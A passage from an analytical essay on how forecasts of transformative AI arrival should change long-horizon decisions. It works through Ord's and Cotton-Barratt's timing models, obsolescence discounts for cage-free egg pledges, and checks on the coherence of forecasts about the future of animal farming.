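Ord applies it to writing a book. After *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's future, he thought there was no time for another. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, the contract, the writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for readers to act on it. But Ord gives only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. If the book would be worth 100 units if it took effect before then and nothing otherwise, and the multiplier is 1, its expected value is 100 × 0.8 × 1 = 80. He now thinks he gave too much weight to the lack of time.

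With a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, the book is worth 50. That is a large loss, but it only changes the decision if the author has something else to do that is nearly as good. Suppose the alternative pays off at once and the book, if it is in time, is worth *k* times as much. The book is the better choice as long as

chance that it is too late < 1 − 1/*k*

A book worth 1.25 times as much as the alternative stops being the better choice once the chance that it will come too late reaches 20%. The limit is 50% for a book worth twice as much and 80% for one worth five times as much. Ord thinks that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time after allowing for AI.

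The foundation's field study is a harder case because it takes ten years. It is worth 100 units if its results are still usable, and the policy study is worth 40, so the field study needs at least a 40% chance of staying usable to match it. If it starts now, it will report around the end of 2036. Ord's median arrival date is 2038, which gives the study slightly more than an even chance of being in time and an expected value above 50 units. Kokotajlo's figures by presidential term give only a 24% chance that AI arrives after January 2037. That lowers the field study's expected value to 24 units, below the policy study's 40.

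But the formula assumes that a late project is worth nothing, whereas Ord claims only that such projects are likely to be "significantly disrupted". If the field results kept a third of their value in a transformed world, Kokotajlo's figures would give the field study 24 + 76 × ⅓, or about 49, making it the better choice again. The foundation therefore has as much reason to ask how much of a project's value would survive AI's arrival as to ask when AI will arrive.

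Another simplification makes late projects look too good. Ord's 80% treats the book as if it did all its good on the payoff date. If its influence is spread evenly over the next five years, and AI is equally likely to arrive in any year that it hasn't arrived already, the book keeps about 70% of its value instead of 80%. With a 50% chance of arrival in the first five years, it keeps about 34% instead of 50%. (A reduction of this kind is an obsolescence discount.)

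The last term in the formula, the multiplier for working now, can matter more than the dates. Ord expects AI safety and governance to attract far more people later, so direct work on them is especially valuable now. Suppose an author could either do safety research worth 5 units that takes effect almost at once or write a book worth 10. If the book has a 20% chance of being too late, its expected value is 8, which is still more than 5. But if the research does twice as much good now because so few people are doing it, it is worth 10, and the author should do it instead. If a funder has already scored the problem for neglectedness, the multiplier should cover only the difference between now and later, so that the same shortage of researchers isn't counted twice.

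### Planning for the median date

The later a project finishes, the lower its chance of being in time, but a plan built around the median arrival date treats this gradual decline as a sudden drop. Someone who takes Kokotajlo's 2030 as the date would give full value to a project that finishes in 2029 and none to one that finishes in late 2031. By his figures, the earlier project has more than a one-in-four chance of being too late, and the later one has a chance of between 37% and 50% of being in time. The planner would also do nothing about the 28% chance that AI arrives during the current presidential term.

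Ord worries that ministers who hear that the experts are uncertain will make a different mistake and pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because the experts also consider it credible that it won't.

### Earlier work on timing

Ord wrote *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* for the Global Priorities Project in 2014. (An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term potential.) He started from the idea that people see distant problems poorly. Someone who spends a decade on making AI safe may find that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that the industry would have solved it anyway. Ord thought specific research done decades early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

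Other work is worth more when it comes early. A change of direction helps most before a field has gone far the wrong way, and skills are more useful to someone with a whole career ahead. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He also noted that some research has to be done in stages, each building on the last, though he was least sure how much this mattered. In a survey at the time, the experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Ord therefore recommended about a decade of recruiting, training and choosing a direction, with most of the specific research to follow.

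That advice depends on AI arriving late. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what follows if it might not. Many people will have a chance to work on AI that arrives in fifty years, but only those already at work can prepare for AI that arrives soon. He compared safety work aimed at arrival within 20 years with work aimed at arrival 20 to 70 years away:

value of early-arrival work ÷ value of late-arrival work = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × ratio of crowding

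Relevance adjusts for people's better understanding of near problems. Crowding is the total work that the late problem will eventually receive, divided by the total for the early problem. The formula includes crowding because Cotton-Barratt assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. The benefit of one more researcher is then inversely proportional to the total work.

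Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22 for the probability ratio, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for crowding. By these estimates, early-arrival work was 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable, although the researchers thought early arrival much less likely. In a second model, work done today mainly attracted more work later. The ratio of work already done on the two problems, with a median estimate of 3, replaced relevance and crowding. This gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which made work on the late problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

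Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was hugely better, and that people were perhaps neglecting early arrival. The estimates varied too widely to justify a much stronger conclusion. The first model gives about 0.12 with everyone's lowest estimates and 153 with everyone's highest.

The probabilities have changed a great deal since then. Ord's median of 2038 is twelve years away, which makes arrival within 20 years more likely than not. If the odds are even and the other medians stay as they were, the two models give 15 and 3, and both favour work on early arrival. The other medians have very probably changed, because many more people work on AI safety now than in 2015, but they would have to change a lot to reverse the result.

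### One person's choice and the whole portfolio

Hedging means giving up some expected gain to avoid doing very badly in one possible future. A field hedges by having some people prepare for early arrival even if late arrival is more likely. We can use Cotton-Barratt's assumption about extra effort to calculate how many. Suppose a fund can pay ten researchers and thinks early arrival has a 30% chance. If nobody else will ever work on the problem, three should prepare for early arrival and seven for late, because one more person would then add the same expected value on either side (0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.7 ÷ 7). If others will later put the equivalent of twenty researchers into the late problem, nine should prepare for early arrival and one for late, which brings the late total to twenty-one (0.3 ÷ 9 = 0.7 ÷ 21).

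A single researcher's best choice depends on what others are doing. If twelve people already prepare for early arrival, a thirteenth adds about 0.3 ÷ 12 = 0.025. If 21 people work on late arrival, now or in the future, the same researcher adds 0.7 ÷ 21 = 0.033 by joining them. The researcher should then work on late arrival, even though most of today's researchers should work on early arrival. Talent can outweigh these differences. Someone who is three times better at training students than at urgent technical work should probably train students and leave the hedging to the people who decide how the field spends its money.

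Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that AI safety specialists are betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, though he admits that it is hard to see all of their work.

Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it depends on transformative AI arriving after 2027, or if it has no fallback in case AI takes longer. This standard is sensible for a government or a whole field, but poor for judging individual projects, because it would rule out every book and doctorate, including those that are still worth half their value after allowing for AI.

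### Research for a later and different world

The longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the less the world will resemble today's. Ord imagines it arriving in 2035. Other politicians would be in office, and other companies might lead the industry. The underlying technology could also be new, since large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. American limits on chip exports to China might have backfired by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry and thirteen years to do it. Work that depends on today's companies and laws would lose much of its value. Ord also advises people not to make confident predictions now that would discredit them if AI came late.

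Work lasts better when it produces people and ideas with many possible uses, as founding a field or an organisation, training students, and doing foundational research do. Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded in 2009. It now has more than 10,000 members, who pledge part of their income to charity. He also cites AI governance. Ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by the term, and the field now employs hundreds of people.

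These examples show how much a slow project can grow, but Ord chose them because they succeeded. Most new organisations stay small or close, and a funder has to include those failures when estimating what a new one is worth. Growth also takes time to compound. If a training programme doubles its number of graduates every two years, half of its graduates after ten years will have finished in the last two. An early arrival of AI would therefore remove more of the programme's value than the average payoff date suggests.

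### The case for concentrating on early arrival

One commenter agreed that the probability distribution over arrival dates should be wide, but thought most people should focus on early dates. He gave roughly a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Other experts' later dates didn't change his view much. Since his estimates are for automated research rather than a transformed world, the chance that a book taking five years to write would come too late would be somewhat lower than 50%, unless the rest of the economy changed almost at once.

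He also thought each hour of work counts for more if AI comes soon, because the situation is more dangerous and easier to foresee. He claimed that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, but work aimed at late arrival is much less useful if AI comes early.

This last claim could decide which work to choose. Suppose work aimed at early arrival is worth 10 if AI comes early, and work aimed at late arrival is worth 12 if it comes late. If each is worthless in the other case, a researcher should choose early-arrival work when the chance of early arrival is above 12/22, or about 55%. If early-arrival work is still worth 6 when AI comes late, the threshold falls to 37.5%. Someone who puts the chance at 50% would switch from late-arrival to early-arrival work because of this change alone.

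The claim is plausible for technical safety research. A method for detecting when an AI system deceives its users would probably help whether the dangerous systems come in 2028 or 2040. The claim is less convincing for work on particular companies and laws, which Ord expects to change. It can be false outside AI safety. The foundation's one-year study of how the ministry buys medicines would be useful if AI came early, but by 2036 the ministry may buy them in a completely different way.

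## Cage-free egg campaigns: discounting work that AI may make obsolete

Some projects bring benefits early and are meant to keep bringing them for decades. In a cage-free campaign, a charity presses a supermarket or restaurant chain to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Hens benefit as soon as the company changes its suppliers. A charity that counts thirty years of this benefit assumes that the company, the egg industry and the promise will all still exist in the 2050s.

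Anima International, an animal charity that campaigns across Europe, described its cage-free programme as its most important in 2025. That year it also asked for advice on how transformative AI should change advocates' plans. Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025) responded with *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, based on two to three days of work. They mostly think about AI, know less about animal advocacy, and want readers to treat the review as rough notes. The review is useful to other planners mainly because it turns a vague worry about AI into a number.

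### Before and after the change

Vaintrob and West divide the future into two eras. In the "normal(ish)" era, a planner can picture today's world, adjusted for trends already visible. In the transformed era, AI has upended almost everything, perhaps including how governments work and whether people keep animals. They expect little about the world to be the same by 2035, though they accept that AI progress could stall. They also expect the change to be gradual, so the split into two eras is a simplification.

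Their rule is to count what a project achieves before the change and treat its later effects as roughly zero, unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last. If McDonald's will probably honour a cage-free pledge for ten years, the charity should count ten years of reduced suffering. West later explained that he meant only that nobody should assume by default that the pledge will keep its value, and that he wasn't predicting McDonald's would drop it.

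One reply is that the transformed era could contain so many animals that even a tiny chance of helping them outweighs everything else. Vaintrob and West reject this because they think unforeseen effects in such a world are about as likely to be harmful as helpful.

### How the discount works

Anima's campaigns in Poland already had an obsolescence discount. Šimčikas, in *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, had estimated how long a pledge makes a difference by adding up, for every future year,

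(share of hens out of cages with the pledge − share without it) × chance that the pledge still matters

The first share falls slowly as companies merge, forget or return to cheaper systems. The second rises, mainly because the European Union may ban cages anyway. The total came to 26 years. As a rough check, Šimčikas assumed that a company carries out its pledge in 2025 and that a ban would have forced the same change around 2055.

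The last term discounts for the chance that pledges become irrelevant, which Šimčikas guessed was 1.5% a year until 2049, 2.5% a year from 2050 to 2150, and 1% a year after that. Possible causes included human extinction, the collapse of society, meat grown from cells, and hens bred not to suffer. After 25 years at 1.5%, the chance that a pledge still matters is 0.985²⁵, or 69%. Another 12 years at 2.5% bring it down to about half, so the median pledge stays relevant for 37 years.

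Vaintrob and West drew a steeper curve to allow for AI, and the median fell to 9 years. They describe this as a model with a 10% loss per year, call it oversimplified, and don't strongly endorse it. With a constant yearly chance *r* of obsolescence, the share of value left after *t* years is

(1 − *r*)ᵗ

At 10% a year, half the value is gone after 6.6 years, since 0.9^6.6 is about 0.5. A median of 9 years requires either a lower rate, about 7.4%, or a 10% rate that starts about two and a half years from now. The difference would change the tropical-disease foundation's decision. At 10% a year, its ten-year field study is worth 35 units, less than the policy study's 40, but at 7.4% it is worth 46. The two projects tie at about 8.8%.

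The table converts several views into constant yearly rates. Ord's and Kokotajlo's rows use their forecasts from the previous section.

| View | Yearly chance of obsolescence | Years until half the value is gone | Value left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commenter on the review who expects AI to take about 20 years to automate remote work | 3% | 23 | 74% |
| Ord's median of 2038 | 5.6% | 12 | 56% |
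| Vaintrob and West's 9-year median | 7.4% | 9 | 46% |
| Vaintrob and West's 10% model | 10% | 6.6 | 35% |
| Kokotajlo's chance of arrival after January 2037 | 13% | 5 | 24% |

A constant discount rate is easy to use, but the rate should fall over time. Ord gives a 10% chance that transformative AI takes more than a century, whereas a constant rate of 5.6% a year implies only a 0.3% chance. Someone who agrees with Ord should therefore use a higher rate for the next decade or two and a lower one later. Constant rates undervalue the few projects whose benefits could last for generations.

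### What the discount does to a ranking

Cutting the median from 37 years to 9 reduces a pledge's value by less than three quarters. Suppose a pledge makes its full difference for thirty years, until a ban would have forced the change anyway. Šimčikas's rates leave about 24 years of benefit, and a rate of 7.4% leaves about 12. The value falls by half because the original estimate already excluded the distant years, when the two curves differ most.

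Halving one programme's estimated value can still change its rank. Šimčikas estimated that future cage-free work in Poland would improve 62 years of animal life per dollar, while helping residents to block new factory farms would affect 55. The discount cuts the cage-free figure to about 31. Farm-blocking loses less because it mostly delays production by a year or less, with a small chance of a ten-year effect. If its effects begin three years from now, it keeps roughly 70% of its value, or 38 animal-years per dollar, and moves ahead. Šimčikas trusts the farm-blocking estimate less than any other part of the model, so the change in ranking is a reason to study how quickly farms reappear elsewhere before moving money. The campaign for slower-growing meat chickens would probably lose more value than either, because nearly all its expected value comes from a 3% chance of changing the whole Polish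 industry for 25 years.

Vaintrob and West feel fairly strongly that charities should discount in this way, but they don't know how much it would change advocates' priorities. A charity also has to check whether its estimate counts years of impact. The Humane League (THL), another animal charity, doesn't multiply its cage-free estimate by years of impact, because it believes the companies would not have changed without advocacy. Discounting that estimate for lost years would subtract years it never counted.

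Companies and governments also drop or delay cage-free commitments for reasons unrelated to AI. Open Philanthropy reported that Albertsons and Marriott had quietly removed their pledges to become fully cage-free, and that Arizona's governor had delayed the state's ban on caged eggs by seven years. Laws may still last longer than pledges. One commenter on Šimčikas's estimate cited a study by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff of more than 800 American state policies that voters decided in close referendums. Passing a policy raised the chance that it was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. This is good evidence about ordinary politics since 1900, but much weaker evidence about a world in which AI has replaced most human work.

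### A cut-off at ten years

Vaintrob and West also suggest the cruder method of ignoring any benefit more than ten years away. The table compares this with a 10% yearly discount, for projects that do the same amount of good each year they operate.

| When the benefit comes | Years of benefit, undiscounted | At 10% a year | With a ten-year cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts now, lasts 5 years | 5 | 4.1 | 5 |
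| Starts now, lasts 30 years | 30 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Starts in 8 years, lasts 30 years | 30 | 4.1 | 2 |
| Starts in 12 years, lasts 30 years | 30 | 2.7 | 0 |

For a cage-free pledge that takes effect immediately, the two methods agree closely. They come apart for slow projects, and most research is slow.

The length of the cut-off also matters, as a commenter on the review showed using the Shrimp Welfare Project, which supplies producers with electrical stunners that make shrimp unconscious before slaughter. The commenter assumed that it takes a year to get from a donation to a signed agreement and another seven months to get the stunner working, so shrimp start to benefit after 1.58 years. The commenter had counted ten years of impact from that point. A five-year cut-off leaves 3.42 of those years, or 34% of the value. A ten-year cut-off leaves 8.42 years, or 84%. A 10% yearly discount leaves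 about 52%.

With either cut-off, only one of the commenter's recommended projects on invertebrate welfare, the stunners, still deserved money. All the others involved research, which would take much longer to help an animal. A gradual discount is less severe. At 10% a year, a study that takes three years longer than another to affect what farmers do must be worth 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.37, times as much.

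### McDonald's in 2050

The strongest reply to the review came from the animal-welfare grantmaker Lewis Bollard, who listed six things that might have happened to McDonald's cage-free pledge by 2050. The pledge is irrelevant in three of these scenarios and could still matter in the other three, and he thought the first three were not obviously more likely. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, assigned probabilities to the six scenarios.

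| The world in 2050 | Could the pledge still matter, according to Bollard? | Dickens's probability |
|---|---|---|
| No physical humans are left | No | 65% |
| People survive but eat completely different food | No | 15% |
| People eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's | No | Low |
| The world changes radically but McDonald's survives | Yes | Low |
| AI matters about as much as the internet did | Yes | Almost zero |
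| Nobody has built AGI | Yes | 15% |

West answered that even futures that sound normal are probably stranger than they seem. If machines do all the work at McDonald's, the economy has changed so much that someone has probably found a more profitable way to produce eggs than battery cages. The new method might be kinder or crueller, but a pledge about cages wouldn't affect it. He also pointed out that companies already treat a 40% rise in egg prices as a good enough excuse to abandon their pledges, and that the arrival of robot managers would give them a stronger excuse.

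The point about excuses is persuasive, but it partly weakens the case for a large AI discount. If pledges are already this fragile, a careful estimate should have excluded many of them before any adjustment for AI.

West agreed that pledges shouldn't lose much value if AI turns out like the internet. So he and Bollard disagree about the rule itself only where the world changes radically and McDonald's survives. In the last two rows the change never comes, and the rule would count the pledge's benefits as usual. (West added that AGI might be missing because of a nuclear war, which would be bad for pledges as well.)

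To see how much each disagreement matters, suppose a pledge brings ten years of benefit before any change and could bring twenty more afterwards. Bollard gave no probabilities, but equal weights fit what he wrote, and with those he would count 10 + 20 × 3/6 = 20 years. The review's rule excludes the scenario in which McDonald's survives a radical change, which lowers the total to 10 + 20 × 2/6, or about 16.7. With Dickens's weights, the rule gives 10 + 20 × 0.15 = 13 years, and dropping it could add at most one year, since his other figures leave only 5% for the remaining scenarios. Moving from Bollard's weights to Dickens's therefore lowers the total by six to seven years without the rule and by 3.7 years with it. Adopting the rule lowers it by 3.3 years with Bollard's weights and by at most one with Dickens's. So the probabilities matter more than the rule, especially the probability that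 AI changes little, which a ten-year cut-off sets to zero.

Freitas-Groff objected to the review on this ground. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that AGI would either take over ten years to have its impact or not be that radical, which corresponds to a yearly rate below 6.7%.

Dickens also doubted that McDonald's would survive because he expects AI to bring roughly a thousand years' worth of change within a decade, and people a thousand years ago could not have imagined McDonald's. Michael St Jules replied that most of the same people would still be alive after ten years, with many of the same tastes. He thinks values change mainly because new generations replace old ones, and that longer lives could slow this down. So even if technology changes as fast as Dickens expects, people may still want much the same food.

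St Jules also described how the pledge could survive but make no difference. If automation makes people very rich, they may be willing to pay a little more for cage-free eggs without any pledge. In Šimčikas's formula, this raises the share of hens that would be out of cages anyway, and the charity can't take credit for those hens.

Since the review, *The future will be weirder than that* has argued that the only plausible futures are one in which AI progress slows and one in which superintelligent AI makes the world unrecognisable. This rules out transformed economies that still have factory farms. In the later discussion of *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, a commenter thought there was a decent chance that AI won't be very transformative, or won't be soon, and that people could reasonably bet their careers on it. Both can be right if today's campaigns can improve only the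 futures without radical change.

### Which research to fund

Vaintrob and West would first look for decisions about animals that could become very hard to reverse. Their example is a law instructing the United States Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products. If such a law survived into a transformed economy, perhaps with AI enforcing it, farms might keep producing meat that nobody eats. An international agreement protecting "historical practices" could have a similar effect.

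The review found no concrete opportunity to prevent decisions of this kind, but little effort went into looking. It recommends paying researchers to search before anyone commits large sums. The whole field had spent less than a month on many of the ideas the review considered, so even a few months of work could turn up better ones and would cost little. The search still has to meet the review's own standard, which requires a specific reason to think that a decision will last and that its effects on animals are predictable.

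Decisions that look friendly to animals can also do harm if they become permanent. West gave the example of the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which grants every being a right against genetic changes that threaten its healthy functioning. He feared that locking in this right would stop people from altering farmed animals to feel less pain.

The other long-term investment they favour is flexible capacity, meaning people, money and knowledge that advocates can redirect once AI's effects are clearer. For the years before the change, they favour AI tools that help charities enforce existing pledges, and fundraising from people who have invested in AI.

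They would not spend much on research programmes that would be useful only if AI transforms the world in a particular way, or on building a mass movement around AI and animals. They are also doubtful about campaigns against precision livestock farming, in which farmers use sensors and software to manage animals. Lobbying for new rules would take years, and the rules would fit only farms as they are now.

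They are more ambivalent about attempts to make AI systems care about animals. Developers could train future systems by entirely different methods, which would undo the work. Economic pressure might matter more than any system's values, just as it now makes kinder farms hard to run whatever the farmer thinks. A system with a narrow goal, such as improving conditions on farms, might even keep farms open to improve them. They would leave this work to people who are well placed to do it, and they wouldn't move money to it from other promising projects.

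Other advocates want a faster response. Jamie Harris wrote *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* as a wake-up call. Another proposal that Vaintrob and West cite is to aim to align advanced AI, and the people who control it, with animals' interests by 2030, while continuing some work in case AI comes much later. A commenter on the review suggested that donors who expect AI within about ten years should invest their money and give it away once they can see what has changed.

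### Few researchers and many doubts

According to a later research agenda on transformative AI and animals, at most about a dozen people spend any of their paid working time on the field, and a few dozen more write or volunteer occasionally. Nearly all the paid work is organising, training and discussing strategy. More than 300 people attended the largest conference on AI and animals in 2025, so interest has grown much faster than the number of projects that might help animals. *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem*, from 2026, lists 96 papers, videos and other sources and calls the field one of the most pressing opportunities to prevent suffering.

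The agenda's open questions include whether animals will still be numerous after transformative AI arrives, whether their fate will differ much between AI futures, and whether anyone can influence it. A good project must aim for a change that would be an improvement and bring it about without causing greater harm along the way. A campaign for rules on wildlife in space, for instance, might succeed and still leave animals worse off than if nobody had raised the subject.

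In practice, the agenda requires founders to write down their assumptions before they start. They should record how likely they think each course of AI development is, how they expect AI systems to keep or lose their values, and what would change if China built a more advanced system than the United States. They should also commit to reconsidering when events prove an assumption wrong, and have alternatives ready.

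A companion list covers projects that two people could start with a year's funding, and describes none of them as strongly compelling. Some of the doubts it raises follow.

| Proposal | Main doubt |
|---|---|
| AI tools that help people deliberate and compromise | Many steps have to go right before animals benefit |
| Rules against spreading wildlife to other planets | Little chance of success, and early publicity could backfire |
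| General AI safety work | A future that is good for humans may not be good for animals |
| Promises from AI companies to consider all sentient beings | Hard to obtain, and more demands could make companies less cooperative |
| A fund that waits until AI's course is clearer | Nobody knows how to tell when it should spend |
| An open-ended search for one outstanding project | Researchers would get little feedback on whether they were right |

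At least one idea has produced experimental results. The organisation CaML reports that specially written training data raised open AI models' scores for compassion towards animals, and that the effect lasted through standard further training. This is relevant to Vaintrob and West's doubt about whether such changes persist, but it only shows persistence within a given model, and they worried mainly about later systems that developers train in new ways.

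Charities could also test the discount rate they assume, but they would learn slowly. Ordinary failures happen one company at a time, so a charity can count them and adjust. Transformative AI could make every pledge obsolete at once, and it might not affect the figures before then. Suppose a charity initially thinks the yearly chance of this is equally likely to be 3% or 10%. The chance of five years without such a change is 86% at the lower rate and 59% at the higher one, so after five such years the charity should still give the higher rate a 41% chance. It could learn sooner by watching for changes that should come first, such as egg producers starting to redesign their farms around AI.

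## The future of animal farming: can AI be unpredictable and its effect on one field be forecast?

Vaintrob and West discount cage-free pledges because they think nobody can predict how a world transformed by AI will work. Yet in the same review they predict that animals will probably stop being worth farming at some point, because some technology, perhaps one that nobody has thought of yet, will do the same job for less. They expect hens and pigs to be replaced much as tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons. On this basis, they tentatively advise advocates who want to help animals after the change to focus mostly on wild ones, which people may keep because they love nature.

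It may be inconsistent to call AI's effects unpredictable and still forecast its effect on animal farming. If the future is too strange to predict whether McDonald's will keep a promise about eggs, it should also be too strange to predict whether farms will still keep hens.

Some questions about the future are much easier to answer than others, but this objection assumes that everything AI affects is equally hard to foresee. Someone in 1900 who had no idea what cars would look like in 1950 could still have expected fewer horses on the streets of London. Vaintrob and West's two claims might be compatible in the same way, depending on their reason for expecting the outcome and on whether the probabilities behind it add up.

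### Predicting the result without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays chess better than some lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky can't foresee either man's moves. He can only guess the move that looks best to him, and since he is far weaker than both players, he would guess the same move for either. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change his prediction for any single move, but it does lead him to put more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. He can't say which of the vast number of winning positions will come up, but a draw or a loss for Kasparov would count against his belief.

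His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't say whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident it will end up at the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town. He only has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

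An outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it, even when nobody is steering toward it. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads will be between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time, because the luck averages out. A ball in a pinball machine reaches the bottom whichever pins it hits, because the table slopes. These predictions can fail if the coin is biased or someone catches the ball, and a prediction based on someone's goal can fail if they have other plans. Anyone who forecasts the end of animal farming should be able to say whether they are relying on luck averaging out, a steady push in one direction, or someone's goal.

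*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) seems to take the opposite view. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that creating minds more intelligent than ours would be a point at which "our models must be discarded". He thought the first people to feel this were authors who tried to work out carefully what technology would do and found "an opaque wall across the future". He also thought a much smarter mind would differ from ours in more than speed, and doubted that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

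This is a good argument against predicting what such a mind will think of, but a weaker one against predicting results. A dog can expect dinner without knowing what its owner does at the office. Even so, its confidence may be misplaced. In an example of Bertrand Russell's, a farmer feeds a chicken every day of its life until he wrings its neck. The dog and the chicken make the same prediction from the same evidence, but the dog is right because its owner wants to keep it, which the dog cannot check.

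Vinge himself made predictions about the arrival of superhuman intelligence and what would follow. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, based mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work in the meantime. He was also sure that laws couldn't prevent superhuman intelligence, because automation gives such an advantage that a country that banned it would only let someone else get there first. He based this prediction on a goal he thought all the competitors shared, rather than on their particular moves. He even guessed that progress would be much faster afterward and that machines of roughly human ability would still have plenty of uses. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less than it seems. They both think a superhuman intelligence's moves are unforeseeable, but Yudkowsky is more hopeful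 about how many of the results people can predict.

### What the farming forecast needs

Chess suits this kind of forecast unusually well. Yudkowsky notes that he knows Kasparov's motives "within the confines of the chess board". Kasparov wants to win, both players know what counts as winning, and the rules stay the same. With advanced AI, nobody can be sure what the systems will aim for, who will direct them or which laws will still hold. Anyone who predicts that superintelligent AI will end factory farming simply because it will be so clever has considered its ability but not its goals.

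Vaintrob and West's forecast depends on competition rather than on what AI systems want. Someone has to be able to sell food more cheaply without animals, and buyers have to accept it. That is a better basis for the forecast than AI's cleverness, but oxen and pigeons are imperfect precedents. People who used them wanted a ploughed field or a delivered message, and had little reason to mind if a machine did the job. Some people who buy beef do mind whether it came from a cow, and so far many have been slow to accept substitutes. Meat companies will have AI too, and could use it to make farming cheaper and to lobby for laws that protect them. Vaintrob and West accept that nostalgia could keep farms going, or that people might find new uses for animals.

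Breaking the forecast into parts shows how much each of these doubts matters. Suppose that, in a world that AI transforms gradually, there is a 90% chance that a cheaper substitute for most meat, milk and eggs exists by 2050. Suppose also that if it exists, there is an 80% chance that most buyers accept it, and if they do, an 83% chance that no law or subsidy keeps the farms open anyway. The chance that farming collapses in this way is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.83, or about 60%, even though the substitute itself is 90% likely to exist.

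Forecasting what will happen to farming is also different from forecasting what a pledge will do to it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a transformed world has no farms, whether or not companies made pledges. The pledge then has no effect. In the other 30% of cases, farms survive in some unfamiliar form, and the pledge might do 10 units of good or, by blocking something better, 10 units of harm. If these are equally likely, the pledge's expected effect is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10) = 0.

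Someone with these views is fairly confident that farming will end and has no idea whether the pledge would help. The first claim supports the second, though the two looked contradictory, because the likely end of farming is one reason to expect nothing from the pledge after the change. The weak point is the assumption that good and bad effects are equally likely. If the pledge had a 60% chance of helping, its expected effect would be 0.3 × (6 − 4) = 0.6 units.

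### Checking that the probabilities fit together

A forecast about a field has to agree with the forecaster's own beliefs about AI. For any list of scenarios that covers everything and doesn't overlap,

chance of the outcome = sum, over all scenarios, of (chance of the scenario × chance of the outcome in that scenario)

A forecast for the field is coherent if it equals the average of the forecasts for each scenario, weighted by how likely each scenario is.

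We can apply this to farming by extending the foundation's three scenarios from 2036 to 2050. Farming has "collapsed" if people then keep fewer than a tenth as many land animals for food as they do now. Even this definition leaves some cases unclear. Vaintrob and West imagine living bioreactors that make a useful protein, and somebody would have to decide whether those are animals. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of little change anywhere from 20% to 60%, and thinks gradual transformation is twice as likely as abrupt transformation. The table compares the collapse with a less dramatic outcome. All the figures are invented.

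| Outcome by 2050 | Chance under little change | Under gradual transformation | Under abrupt transformation | Forecast if little change has 20% | Forecast if little change has 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal farming collapses | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 58% | 34% |
| Animal farming employs fewer people than today | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 85% | 83% |

If the probability of little change is 20%, the probability of gradual transformation is about 53% and that of abrupt transformation about 27%. The chance of collapse is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.53 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.9, or about 58%. The forecaster can't honestly narrow the range of 34% to 58% without learning something about AI.

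The jobs forecast hardly moves. If farms survive, machines will probably do more of the work, and if farms disappear, the jobs go with them. A person can therefore be thoroughly unsure about the course of AI and still give a sharp forecast about employment on farms. One subtraction and one multiplication tell the two cases apart:

change in the forecast = change in the scenario's chance × (chance of the outcome in that scenario − average chance in the others)

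The chance of collapse averages 0.7 across gradual and abrupt transformation, compared with 0.1 under little change. Raising the probability of little change by 0.4 therefore lowers the collapse forecast by 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.1), or 24 percentage points. For jobs, the average across the same two scenarios is 0.867, and the forecast falls by less than 3 points. These averages also assume a two-to-one split between gradual and abrupt transformation. If the forecaster has no view on that split either, the range widens to 30–74% for collapse but only to 82–88% for jobs.

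The classic argument for the averaging rule is that a bookmaker can take money from a forecaster who breaks it, whatever happens to farming. The forecaster with 20% on little change should put the chance of collapse at 58% but announces 80%, so she would think 80 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if farming collapses. By her own figures, a ticket that pays $1 if there is little change and farming collapses is worth 2 cents, and the matching tickets for gradual and abrupt transformation are worth 32 and 24 cents. A bookmaker can buy those three from her for 58 cents and sell her the single ticket for 80. If farming collapses, the bookmaker owes her $1 on the single ticket and collects $1 on one of the three. If it doesn't, nobody owes anything, so she loses 22 cents either way. A foundation faces no bookmaker, but it makes a similar mistake if it plans one programme around the 80%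 and another around the separate scenarios.

### Sharp forecasts that break the rule

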